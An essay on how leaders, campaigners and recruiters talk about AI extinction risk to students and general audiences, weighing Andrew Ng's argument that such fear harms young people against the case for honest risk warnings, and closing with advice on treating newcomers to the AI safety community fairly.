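Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who also teaches and invests in the field, asks whether talk of human extinction is scaring students away from careers that would be good for them and for society. In *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*, a letter in The Batch, he reports that high-school students had said they were apprehensive about AI because they had heard it might cause human extinction and didn't want to be part of that. He had sought out people who feared this outcome and found their arguments vague and impossible to disprove.

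Ng has kept to this position. Constantin (2026) reports in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* that Ng sees the latest warnings as a wave of publicity meant to shape regulation. In October he urged students to learn new skills instead of fearing that machines would replace them, according to IANS's *AI unlikely to cause mass job losses, reskilling will create opportunities* (2026).

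Ng's concern about students deserves an answer. Most of them will never join a community that could look after them, and a 16-year-old who gives up computing because of a video may never reconsider. If the danger is as small as Ng thinks, that student will have given up a good career for no good reason.

The evidence is thin, though. Ng's investment fund has a stake in the company that designed the students' courses, and he doesn't say how many students were put off. The same warnings also attract people to the field, including some readers of Yudkowsky's 2022 essay, so they could increase or decrease the total number who enter it. Ng also points out that people can profit from spreading fear, but he invests in AI companies and could profit from calming it.

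The best reply is that the case for warning students depends on whether the warning is true. If the risk of catastrophe is 5%, a student has a serious moral reason not to contribute to it, and anyone who calls the risk science fiction is misleading them. Telling a student only that the chance is 99% is also misleading. Students who hear either message could make a better choice if they knew how much disagreement there is among informed people, and that some careers in AI involve making it safer.

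### What leaders owe young and anxious readers

Campaigners now try to reach far more people than Yudkowsky did in 2022. In April, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a gathering in Berkeley where video creators who usually covered romance novels, climate change or tech tips got advice on warning their audiences about rogue AI. Their viewers haven't chosen to hear about extinction, and a short video leaves little room for a range of forecasts.

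In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) approves of Coxon giving up his Anthropic shares, because it showed that he meant what he said. But Forlini thinks Coxon's warning post is so vague that it is more likely to create anxiety than change. When a friend who reports on arts and culture asked what to do about the "impending AI apocalypse", Forlini couldn't find an answer in the post. Coxon had mainly addressed other researchers, who could at least act on what he said.

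Leaders can share their forecasts and still treat readers well by saying how sure they are and who disagrees, and by telling people who don't work on AI that they needn't change their lives. A public figure who mentions having stopped saving can add what they would live on if they turned out to be wrong. These additions would take only a sentence or two, though they wouldn't protect every vulnerable reader.

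People who recruit students have a greater responsibility to them, because they can see who they are talking to. The former Columbia president wants experienced members to ask newcomers why they think AI safety matters, instead of rushing them towards internships. Someone who had worked with CFAR replied that its workshops deliberately used an intense atmosphere to make people open to new ways of thinking. This person thought that was risky, and was impressed that the staff never used it to promote a conclusion about AI. After learning that student retreats did, they became much less willing to support recruitment at universities. Organisers could also send students home for a month before inviting them to commit to anything.

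Brennan asks the community to be honest with newcomers about their chances of getting a job in AI safety, and not to treat people's lives as pointless if they can't get one. Brennan advises individuals to keep their work, housing and therapy separate, and to have several friends who aren't rationalists. An employer can make that separation easier by paying staff enough to rent a home elsewhere. If a friend's group seems to be going wrong, Brennan recommends staying in touch and talking about ordinary things without making the friend defend the group, so that they still know somebody outside it if they decide to leave.
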